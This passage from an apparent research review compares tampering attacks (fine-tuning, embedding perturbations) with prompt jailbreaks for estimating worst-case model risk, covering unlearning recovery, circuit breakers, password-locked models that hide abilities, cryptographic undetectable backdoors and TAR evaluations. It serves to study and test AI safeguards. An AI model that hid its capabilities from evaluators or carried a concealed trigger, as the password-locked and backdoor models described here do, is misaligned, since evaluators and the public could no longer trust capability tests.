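They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In effect, they assume that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −log p (using natural logarithms) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is a p of about 0.02.

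Tests of this forecasting method on Claude models used prompts asking for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which made the models look safer than they were.

The forecast requires later prompts to come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. The forecast therefore predicts the worst behaviour that many similar prompts would elicit, but does not directly estimate V(f), the most harmful behaviour that any prompt could elicit.

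Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be wrong even without an adaptive attacker. They applied it to toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and it was too low for all eleven models they tested. One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the small sample but present in the larger one. In their artificial example, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts carry suffixes from GCG. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no such prompts, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one.

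A future jailbreak is this kind of rare prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the rare behaviour. They therefore train the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold in the password example. This training requires examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't help with a jailbreak that nobody has thought of.

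Tampering might add the most here, because it doesn't depend on which prompts the tester collected. None of these forecasting studies compared its predictions with a tampering score, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Jones and colleagues considered fine-tuning and prompt optimisation as alternatives to their forecast, and expected these methods to err in both directions. They can find behaviour too rare to ever occur in practice, and they can miss behaviour if the search covers the wrong area or stops too soon.

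## How far can tampering overstate the risk from prompts?

A cautious estimate of the risk from prompts should err on the high side, but an evaluator needs to know roughly by how much. Che and colleagues attacked a model that had undergone representation rerouting (RR). Their best prompt attack brought its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 28%, and their best tampering attack brought it to 66%. A developer might hold back a safe model by trusting the higher figure, or release a dangerous one by trusting the lower.

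The gap varies between unlearning methods. The last column shows the gain from the best prompt attack as a share of the gain from the best tampering attack.

| Method | Gap between best tampering and best prompt attack | Prompt gain as share of tampering gain |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 40 points | 5% |
| RR | 38 points | 5% |
| RepNoise | 35 points | 3% |
| ELM | 33 points | 30% |
| PB&J | 32 points | 3% |
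| RMU + LAT | 25 points | 22% |
| RMU | 23 points | 26% |
| TAR | 7 points | 13% |

These gaps are not yet a measure of overstatement. If T is the accuracy after tampering, L the accuracy after the best prompt attack anyone has found, and V the accuracy under the best possible prompt attack, then

T − L = (T − V) + (V − L).

The first bracket is the overstatement, and the second is what the prompt testers missed. If no prompt can raise the RR model above 28%, all 38 points of its gap are overstatement. If some undiscovered prompt would raise it to 50%, the overstatement is 16 points and the testers missed the other 22.

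Stronger prompt attacks may eventually close the gap with tampering, or it may be that no prompt can do what the tampering did. Failed searches cannot prove that no such prompt exists, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes an empirical proof as intractable.

It is easier to study how a tampering attack could raise a score without exposing anything that prompts could exploit. The attack might teach the model the answers, force it to output them, or push its activations into states that no text produces.

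### Teaching or revealing

Fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers could raise a model's score on a biology test simply because the papers contain some of the answers. This objection applies to several of the fine-tuning runs by Che and colleagues, which used the same collection of papers that the unlearning had targeted. It is weaker for their single training step on harmless biology papers, which used at most 64 × 512 = 32,768 tokens of text, though harmless papers can also contain facts that the test covers.

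Counting training steps doesn't remove the doubt, because we have no reliable baseline for how many steps a model that lacks the same facts would need to learn them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

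I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so the test approximates it. Deeb and Roger divide facts that cannot be guessed from one another into five groups of 157. They make the model unlearn all five groups, retrain it on four, and test it on the fifth. Retraining on the year of one event shouldn't teach the model the year of another, so if accuracy on the fifth group rises, the answers must still have been in the weights.

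They applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions in several subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

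The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts when unlearning had reduced the model's general performance by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, so the model would have regained 81% of the original model's lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

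Deeb and Roger also checked whether retraining could accidentally teach the tested facts. They invented people with random birth years and trained an ordinary model, which had never seen any of these people, on the birth years of four fifths of them. The model's accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, and luck may account for the difference because 31.2% was the best result they could get.

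Retraining doesn't automatically restore forgotten facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing would give at least 25%, so little of the knowledge came back. These low rates make the high rates for the other facts more convincing.

A model might hide each fact separately, so that learning to reveal some would not help it reveal the others. Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some birthdays but still gave others from the same list. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. They warn that the test could still fail if a model hid different facts in different layers. The test also works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

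These results largely answer the objection that fine-tuning teaches the model new knowledge, at least for the short runs that evaluators use. But they don't show that prompts can elicit the knowledge that fine-tuning reveals. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while the information stayed in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the computation that uses the stored information, and there may be no prompt with the same effect. Even if all of RR's 38 points came from knowledge the model already had, some or all of them could still overstate the risk from prompts.

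### Dictating the answer

A perturbation can make a model output text unrelated to anything it learned in training. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) searched for changes to the activations just after the embedding layer that would make a model output random strings of tokens exactly. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the vector of a single input token could determine about 120 output tokens. Because the strings were random, all the information in them came from the attacker.

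Fort found that the longest string an attacker can dictate about half the time follows a simple rule:

t = κ × f × a ÷ n.

Here a is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the share of each vector the attacker may change, and n is the number of texts, each with its own target, on which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ depends on the model and was about 120 for this one.

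Swapping tokens gives an attacker far less control than changing activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, Fort needed to swap about 8 tokens to dictate one output token, but needed to change only 1/24 of one token's activation vector to do the same. The activation attack was therefore about 190 times as strong per input position. Fort explains the difference by the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits. Per bit, the two attacks were equally strong to within a factor of two. An embedding attack can therefore do better than a prompt attack of the same length just because the attacker controls more bits, even if the model has no special weakness.

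On a multiple-choice test, the attacker needs to dictate only one letter per question. Che and colleagues cite Fort's work as their reason for using universal attacks, which make dictation harder because one perturbation must work on many questions at once. By Fort's rule, that may not be enough. With 64 questions and control of one vector, the attacker could dictate 120 ÷ 64, or about 1.9, tokens per question, which is more than the single letter required. This calculation extends the rule well beyond the eight simultaneous texts Fort tested, and it ignores the cap that Che and colleagues put on the size of their perturbations. Still, a universal perturbation might encode the answers to all the questions used to build it.

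The more important protection is to score the attack on questions that weren't used to build it, because a perturbation that just stores the answers to 64 questions won't help the model answer a 65th. Che and colleagues used 64 questions to build their attacks and describe them as held out.

New questions don't rule out shortcuts, though. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) found that a model scored more than 60% on a multiple-choice test about invented authors without having read anything about them, because the wording of the questions and options revealed many of the answers. A universal attack could raise accuracy by making a model rely more on such clues. An evaluator could measure this effect by running the same attack on a model that never learned the subject, much as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

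When the test consists of harmful requests, attackers usually optimise only the opening of the answer. Easley and Farquhar target the first 16 tokens of a harmful response and let the model write the rest. Sixteen tokens can hold little dangerous detail, so a long and accurate answer would have to come mostly from the model's own knowledge.

### States that no text produces

Even a perturbation that reveals real knowledge may do so through activations that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, almost surely moves them outside the set that prompts can produce. The paper concludes that being able to steer a model doesn't show that anyone can exploit it with prompts.

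However, the theorem concerns exact matches, and a jailbreak doesn't need one. A prompt that brings the activations close to the steered state, or changes the same feature by a similar amount, might cause the same behaviour. The jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues studied pushed activations in much the same direction as a tampering attack on refusal. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves for future work how close prompts can generally get to steered states.

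Evaluators limit the size of perturbations to try to keep them realistic, but this only guarantees that the result is close to the original prompt. The attack in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* changes the embeddings of a harmful request so little that replacing every vector with the nearest real token gives back the original request. It still drew harmful answers to between 72% and 79% of requests, depending on the model. Typing the original request would not reproduce the attack. A different prompt might have the same effect, but the perturbation's small size is no evidence that one exists.

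Another remedy is to clip activations to their natural range, as Casper and colleagues do. This rules out extreme values but allows unnatural combinations. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 and always rise and fall together. A clipped perturbation can set one to 0 and the other to 1, which no text would do. A model has thousands of neurons per layer, so many such combinations are possible.

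Neither remedy applies to fine-tuning, which was the most effective kind of tampering in Che and colleagues' experiments. An evaluator can shorten the training or lower the learning rate, but nobody has shown how to choose settings that match what prompts can do.

### When every model fails

Overstatement is most harmful when a tampering attack is *saturated*, meaning it succeeds on every model. If every model's tampering score is 100%, the scores have no variance, so their correlation with prompt-attack success is undefined.

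*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced representation rerouting, a defence against harmful requests, under the name "circuit breakers". The original tests included an embedding attack, which succeeded on 15.7% of requests against one defended model and 9.6% against another. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported 100% success against both after changing the optimiser and the starting text and sampling several responses per attack. The same attack succeeded 100% of the time against ordinary Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models. These results show that the first embedding attack was far too weak, but they don't show whether circuit breakers give any protection against prompts.

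An attack can also distinguish poorly between models even when its success rates are well below 100%. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* compared four models on 520 requests. The success rates of its embedding attack differed by at most 7 percentage points across the models, while those of two prompt attacks, GCG and BEAST, differed by up to 29 and 20 points. GCG succeeded most often against Llama 2, which was the hardest of the four for the embedding attack. BEAST ranked the models more like the embedding attack did, and four models are too few for a firm conclusion. On a second set of requests, the embedding attack failed on all four models for 36% of requests, compared with the 9% expected if failures were independent across models. The limit on the attack's success may therefore depend largely on the requests.

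#### Weakening the attack

Easley and Farquhar found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" against every defence, so they tried to make such an attack informative by weakening it. They first considered limiting the size or direction of the perturbation, but successful attack vectors had almost the same length as the originals and a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. A limit on length or angle could therefore hardly separate strong attacks from weak ones.

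Easley and Farquhar used two other limits instead. One lets the attack change only a fixed share of the numbers in each embedding vector. Gemma 2 9B, the main model in their study, has 3,584 numbers per vector, and the weakest attack could change only 112 of them (1/32). The other limit sets any component of the gradient below a small threshold to zero, so the attack cannot make very fine adjustments. Testers can vary the attack's strength smoothly by changing the share, but Easley and Farquhar describe the threshold as the essential restriction.

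Fort's rule suggests why limiting the share of dimensions an attacker controls might not be enough. With a 20-token prompt and a κ of 120, an attacker who controls 1/32 of each vector could still dictate 120 × 20 ÷ 32 = 75 tokens, and the attack requires dictating only 16. Fort's models differ from Gemma, so this is only a rough guide.

With the threshold in place, Easley and Farquhar tested five versions of Gemma 2 9B. They also ran PEZ, a prompt attack that uses a similar search but replaces each vector with the nearest real token before every run of the model. PEZ could add 60 tokens and had ten tries at each request. Easley and Farquhar's proposed defence, LIRA, trains the model to represent a disguised harmful request internally as it would the plain request, which it refuses. AdLIRA adds an internal attacker to the training.

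| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, all dimensions | PEZ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 38.2 points |
| GradDiff | 93.9% | 44.5% | 49.4 points |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 71.5 points |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 56.0 points |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 47.7 points |

Both attacks rank the five versions in the same order, which is encouraging. But the first three differ by only 1.6 points under the embedding attack, compared with 35 under PEZ. Circuit breakers look almost useless by the embedding score, yet they cut the success of PEZ by more than half. The gap between the two scores also varies from 38 to 72 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from the embedding score would not give an estimate for PEZ. Part of the variation could come from the grading, since people judged the PEZ answers and a language model judged the others.

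Weakening an attack makes its score depend on the threshold the tester chooses, so the level of the score becomes weak evidence of the worst case. The choice can also favour one defence over another. If a defence happens to make gradients small, a rule that ignores small gradients will make it look stronger than it is. Testers could reduce both problems by reporting success over a range of thresholds and shares, and by comparing how strong the attack must be to succeed half the time on each model.

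### Have prompt attacks caught up?

The best way to check an old tampering score is to see what later prompt attacks achieved against the same defence. Circuit breakers have the fullest record. In July 2024, the improved embedding attack had a 100% success rate against them. That October, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tried 200 machine-written suffixes per request against a Llama 2 model with circuit breakers. None worked on its 100 test requests, and on a larger set they succeeded on 10 of 520 requests, or 2%. However, the suffix generator had learned from attacks on the undefended Llama 2 model, so the search had not adapted to the defence. The low success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they first appeared that prompts could not match the embedding attack.

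Four months later, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) attacked a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers. Ordinary GCG, which tries to make the model begin its answer affirmatively, succeeded on 2% of requests. With a new objective that adapts to the model's own responses, GCG succeeded on 23% of requests, and on 50% of a subset of them. The defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of these successes may be less useful to an attacker.

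A tester using only ordinary GCG would have reported 2%, and one using only the embedding attack would have reported 100%. If the true worst case were 23%, the GCG result would have been closer, but its error would have been the dangerous one because it understated the risk. The true worst case is probably higher than 23%, since that is only what one search found.

The rise to 23% supports the embedding result only weakly, because a prediction of 100% could not have been too low. The embedding attack also reached 100% on every ordinary model in the same study, and it might have done so even on a model that no prompt could break.

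In a second case, cited by Deeb and Roger, hand-crafted jailbreaks recovered hazardous knowledge from a model that had been unlearned with RMU and had resisted many automated attacks. Fine-tuning also recovers knowledge from RMU models, so in this case prompts achieved at least part of what tampering can.

Easley and Farquhar found that a better search can narrow the gap between prompt attacks and embedding attacks on an undefended model. On the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, GCG and PEZ with standard settings succeeded on about 2% of requests and PAIR on about 4%, while their restricted embedding attack reached 87%. They then gave PEZ many more steps, longer additions to the prompt and several tries per request, which raised its success substantially. The same extra effort helped GCG much less. On the 9-billion-parameter version, the stronger PEZ reached 57%, compared with 95% for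 the embedding attack. The two model sizes aren't directly comparable, but weak searching clearly accounted for a good part of the original gap.

This evidence is limited to a few defences, and the studies used different base models, requests and graders. In each case, prompt attacks got closer to the tampering score without reaching it. Better prompts might narrow the gap further, or the rest may be impossible for any prompt to close. Researchers could test this more firmly by publishing tampering scores for a varied set of defended models and then inviting new prompt attacks on them over several years. They could start with the 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues released. None of the later prompt attacks described here targeted those models, so it is still unclear how much of RR's 38-point gap a better prompt could close.

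## When does a failed tampering attack give false reassurance?

If a tampering score is too low, a developer may release a model that some prompt can make dangerous. Prompt attacks scored higher than tampering attacks on the original Llama 3 model, but its tampering score was high enough that nobody would have judged it safe. The worrying case is a model in which tampering uncovers almost no harmful behavior but some prompt uncovers a great deal.

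To look for cases where tampering fails but a prompt would succeed, researchers can build models with a hidden ability and a known prompt that reveals it, then test whether tampering finds the ability without that prompt. They can't look for these cases among ordinary models, because they don't know which prompts would work.

### Models with a known password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, they imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiments, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. An attacker's prompt could include the password, so the model's score with the password is a lower bound on its worst case, V(f). The researchers then fine-tuned each model without using the password and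 measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

Fine-tuning mostly worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples did little better than 4. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this kind of transfer often worked even when each area was locked with its own password.

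Performance on multiple-choice questions was harder to recover. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, recovering most of it took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer teaches the model less than a full written answer and is easier to memorise. This matters for WMDP-Bio, which is also multiple-choice, because the fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues included no quiz questions. Those attacks worked on most unlearned models but might not have restored performance in a password-locked model.

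Training on a subject the lock didn't cover was also not very effective. By contrast, one training step on harmless biology papers undid six of eight unlearning methods. So although training on harmless text can easily undo unlearning, it may not reveal an ability hidden in some other way.

#### When good examples are missing

When fine-tuned on poor examples, answers from the weaker model Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B itself but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. They also stayed below that level at explaining mistakes in code, even when trained on good reference explanations, probably because they could not imitate those explanations well. When the examples came from the same source that the locked model had learned to imitate, performance came very close to the ceiling on every task.

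An evaluator can get good example answers to school mathematics problems, but they are harder to get for a task that no available person or model does well. A hidden ability would also be most worrying on such a task. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 had been hiding abilities that the earlier model lacked, the test might have recovered only part of them.

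An evaluator who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. In *expert iteration*, the model attempts many problems, a grader picks the best attempts, and the model trains on those. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, keeping 64 of the model's 640 attempts in each. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but only if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start with. The method did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very poor solver, and it recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens.

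The attack's success depends heavily on how often the model answers correctly before training. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance (0.999^640) of containing no correct answer, and the 64 attempts kept for training would then all be wrong. If the model never produces a serious attempt, the grader has nothing to reward, even though the password would reveal the ability at once.

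These locks may also be easier to open than natural ones, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning an already capable model. To check, they trained models with 18 million parameters on an artificial task and built the lock into some of them from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. However, none of the models had been trained to resist fine-tuning.

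*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more kinds of attack, using password-locked models and a second set with a stronger lock made by a version of circuit-breaker training. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering the activations did not. A tester who had tried only steering would have wrongly judged the ability absent. On a coding task, however, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability from the models with the stronger lock. A failed attack on the activations is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a failed attempt to fine-tune on good examples.

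### Locks that no search can open

Someone with suitable training examples broke all of these locks, but a cryptographic lock may hold even against such a person. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) applies this idea to language models. A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

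A model can hide a secret trigger in the same way that a website protects passwords. A *hash function* H turns any text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the output. Suppose the weights contain H(s), where s is the trigger. For each input x, the model computes H(x) and checks whether it equals H(s). Someone who reads every weight learns H(s) but not s.

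Guessing doesn't help if the secret is long enough. A random 128-bit secret has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion guesses per second, finding it would take about 5 × 10^18 years on average. Gradients don't help either. Changing one bit of the input changes the hash unpredictably, so an input one character away from the secret looks no more promising than any other.

This check alone would not stop a tampering attack. Without knowing the secret s, the attacker could change the activation that records whether the two hashes match, just as Jermyn's Surgeon could flip the switch in the RSA-2048 example. To prevent this, the saboteur also has to encrypt the hidden behaviour with s as the key, so that the weights contain it only in encrypted form. If the attacker then forces the check to succeed, the model decrypts with the wrong key and produces nonsense.

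For such a model, V(f) is high because the right prompt exists, but the score of any feasible tampering attack, T(f), can be close to zero. A practical tampering attack therefore does not give an upper bound on V(f) for every model. The inequality V(f) ≤ T\*(f) still holds when the tampering attacks include every prompt, but T\*(f) is the score of a perfect search, which nobody can carry out for this model.

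Encryption hides only what the saboteur has encrypted. If a model has ordinary knowledge of hazardous biology and the trigger only switches off its refusals, the knowledge is still in the weights in a usable form, and fine-tuning may well bring it out. But fine-tuning can't recover a short instruction or a stored text that the weights contain only in encrypted form, and the evaluator probably wouldn't know to look for it.

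The result also does not refute the conservative estimate for models that nobody has sabotaged, because that estimate is based on how often tampering attacks have outperformed prompt attacks on real models. A model built to be an exception shows that exceptions are possible, but it is not evidence of how common they are among normally trained models.

#### Could an inspector see that something is wrong?

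If the estimate holds only for unsabotaged models, an evaluator would like to check the weights for sabotage. Cryptographers have studied whether this is possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines two degrees of concealment. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is *white-box undetectable* if this is also true of efficient tests that can read every weight.

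An inspector might notice an odd circuit in a model's weights and still be unable to trigger the backdoor it implements. A tampering test fails if it can't trigger the backdoor, and if the backdoor is also undetectable, the evaluator has no warning that the test has failed.

According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the black-box version works for any kind of model because the saboteur can use a digital signature as the trigger. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the first white-box proofs covered only single-layer networks with random weights from a known distribution, which are very far from a language model.

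*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the theory to language models, but it relies on a form of obfuscation that rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. No practical version of this obfuscation exists yet. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks with many layers, backdoored networks can have almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones. Even unlimited computing power would therefore barely help an inspector who has all the weights tell them apart.

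One kind of backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a proof that nobody else can find a single such pair in a reasonable time, even with full access to the network. The proof concerns similar outputs rather than harmful answers, so it doesn't directly describe a jailbreak. But it weakens the hope that better inspection will eventually rule out sabotage.

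#### Can ordinary training create such a lock?

Cryptographic backdoors would be a more general threat if a model could acquire one from its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a model cannot acquire one through a common method of poisoning. In this method, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, and the secret rule affects training only through the labels on these examples.

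The proof shows that if the attack succeeds, the trigger rule can be learned from examples. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. (This V is a rule about inputs, not the worst-case vulnerability V(f).) The attacker trains a model on a labelled sample S, and the trained model responds to triggers but not to other inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned V from examples, and anyone with as many labelled examples from the same source could run it and learn V too. The attacker's training would have failed if the rule were too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule must be.

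The copy inherits the original's errors. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and also on 1% of other inputs, and the two are equally common, the learned rule is wrong on

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%

of inputs. Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

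This suggests that training on data is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident, which is good news for estimates on ordinary models. The theorem doesn't apply to the circuit built by Draguns and colleagues because they write it directly into the weights, which takes deliberate work by someone with access to them.

But the theorem assumes the defender has a set of labelled triggers, which an evaluator usually lacks. Kaneko states that the result concerns recovering the rule from such examples, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. An ordinary password can be very hard to guess even though it is easy to learn from examples. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that works out a rare trigger for itself, as in Christiano's example of the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody trained that behaviour with labelled triggers.

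### Defences built to resist tampering

Tampering can fail without sabotage if a developer has trained the model to resist it, usually because people will download the weights and try to retrain them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand tests that its inventors considered rigorous. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage.

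TAR stood out in the experiments of Che and colleagues. They report that only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 10 points. (Their own results table puts the largest gain from any kind of tampering at 8 points, from 28% to 36%, so one of the two statements is slightly off.)

A low tampering score after this kind of training has at least three possible explanations. The knowledge may be gone, the model may be too damaged to use it, or the attack may have been badly chosen. Only the first would be reassuring, and for TAR the evidence points to the other two.

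#### A broken model also resists attack

The TAR model of Che and colleagues could hardly write, though it kept a good part of its knowledge. It scored 0.12 on the written answers of MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Its scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability fell much less, for example from 0.64 to 0.54 on MMLU.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, show how such damage can be mistaken for safety. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and measured safety and general capability every 100 steps. They scored safety as the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model got wrong. The TAR model scored 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability, and it ranked last when they combined the two scores.

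The safety score of 0.917 is suspiciously high. A model that knew no biology and guessed among four options would get 75% of the questions wrong, for a score of 0.75. This model got about 92% wrong, probably because it was failing to give valid answers at all. An evaluator can spot this by checking whether accuracy has fallen well below chance and by testing general ability before and after the attack.

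*TamperBench* found similar damage in a TAR model with refusal training. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

#### A small change to the attack

TAR's inventors tested its biology version against 28 fine-tuning attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these attacks on the published model, using the inventors' code. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times.

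In the original tests, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, compared with about 70% for the original model before any unlearning. The earlier results fell within the range of the new ones, so the inventors had reported them correctly, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

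When an attack's results vary this much, running it five times makes false reassurance much less likely. If each run has a 40% chance of breaking the defence, a single run will miss the weakness 60% of the time, while five runs will all miss it only about 8% of the time (0.6^5).

Qi and colleagues also worked out why some runs failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients on the TAR model became so large that they changed the weights drastically, and the attack broke the model instead of restoring its knowledge. A standard remedy, called warm-up, is to start with very small steps and gradually increase their size. One of the original attacks used 30 warm-up steps. When Qi and colleagues used 100 and then let the step size shrink again, the attack worked much more reliably.

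The knowledge had therefore still been in the weights, and TAR had obstructed only one way of searching for it. The model also largely recovered after fine-tuning only on the biology papers that TAR was supposed to leave unaffected, so it is unlikely that the attack had simply taught it the answers. But the attack used 1,000 steps with 64 passages each, far more than the 50 steps or fewer that Che and colleagues used, so it is harder to rule out that it taught the model some of them.

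The table compares what testers found on different TAR models, all of which started from the same Llama 3 model.

| TAR model | Test | WMDP-Bio accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint of Che and colleagues | Best of their tampering attacks | 36% |
| Published version 2 | Three fine-tuning attacks, original results | about 25%, 45% and 25% |
| Published version 2 | Same attacks, best of five runs each | over 60% |
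| Published version 1 | No tampering, different prompt format | over 45% |

The last row matters most for predicting prompt attacks. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues instead put the question in a normal chat format and let the model answer in its own words. GPT-4o or a person then matched the answer to one of the options. Accuracy rose from chance to above 45% without changing the weights. The developers' tests had shown version 1 resisting most fine-tuning attacks, but a routine change of format recovered much of the knowledge those attacks had missed. Version 2 fixes this weakness but is overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

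Averaging also hid some of TAR's weakness. The headline result was mean accuracy over all 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same data with different settings. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The mean is then about 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection, but an attacker could simply use one of the two attacks that worked. The original TAR results already showed that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence.

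#### Training against the test

*TamperBench* reduces the risk of a badly chosen attack by trying 40 settings of each attack on each model. It keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's general ability by no more than 10%. With this method, all 21 models scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness on at least one attack. *TamperBench* also cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers break the best defences within several hundred.

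Another experiment in *TamperBench* shows that a defence tuned to withstand one weak attack can still fail against a stronger one. The researchers weakened a LoRA fine-tuning attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training examples harmful. They then searched for the settings of a defence called Booster that best withstood this attack. On the Qwen3-8B model, harmfulness after the weak attack was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. But under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of every defence they tuned.

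An evaluator who used the weak attack would have rated this model among the safest available. Nobody measured the model's vulnerability to prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the low score was misleading about that vulnerability. It does show how a score can stop measuring robustness. A low score may well mean that the suppression is robust if nobody has trained the model against the attack, but once a developer selects models for low scores on that attack, it may only mean that the attack has stopped working.

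A developer could lower a model's tampering score from 65% to 30% in two ways. One is to remove the knowledge, which would also lower accuracy under prompt attacks. The other is to make the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, as TAR does. Prompt attacks don't involve fine-tuning, so they would work as well as before. The two models would have very different worst cases, but a correlation measured on earlier models would predict the same vulnerability for both because their tampering scores are the same.

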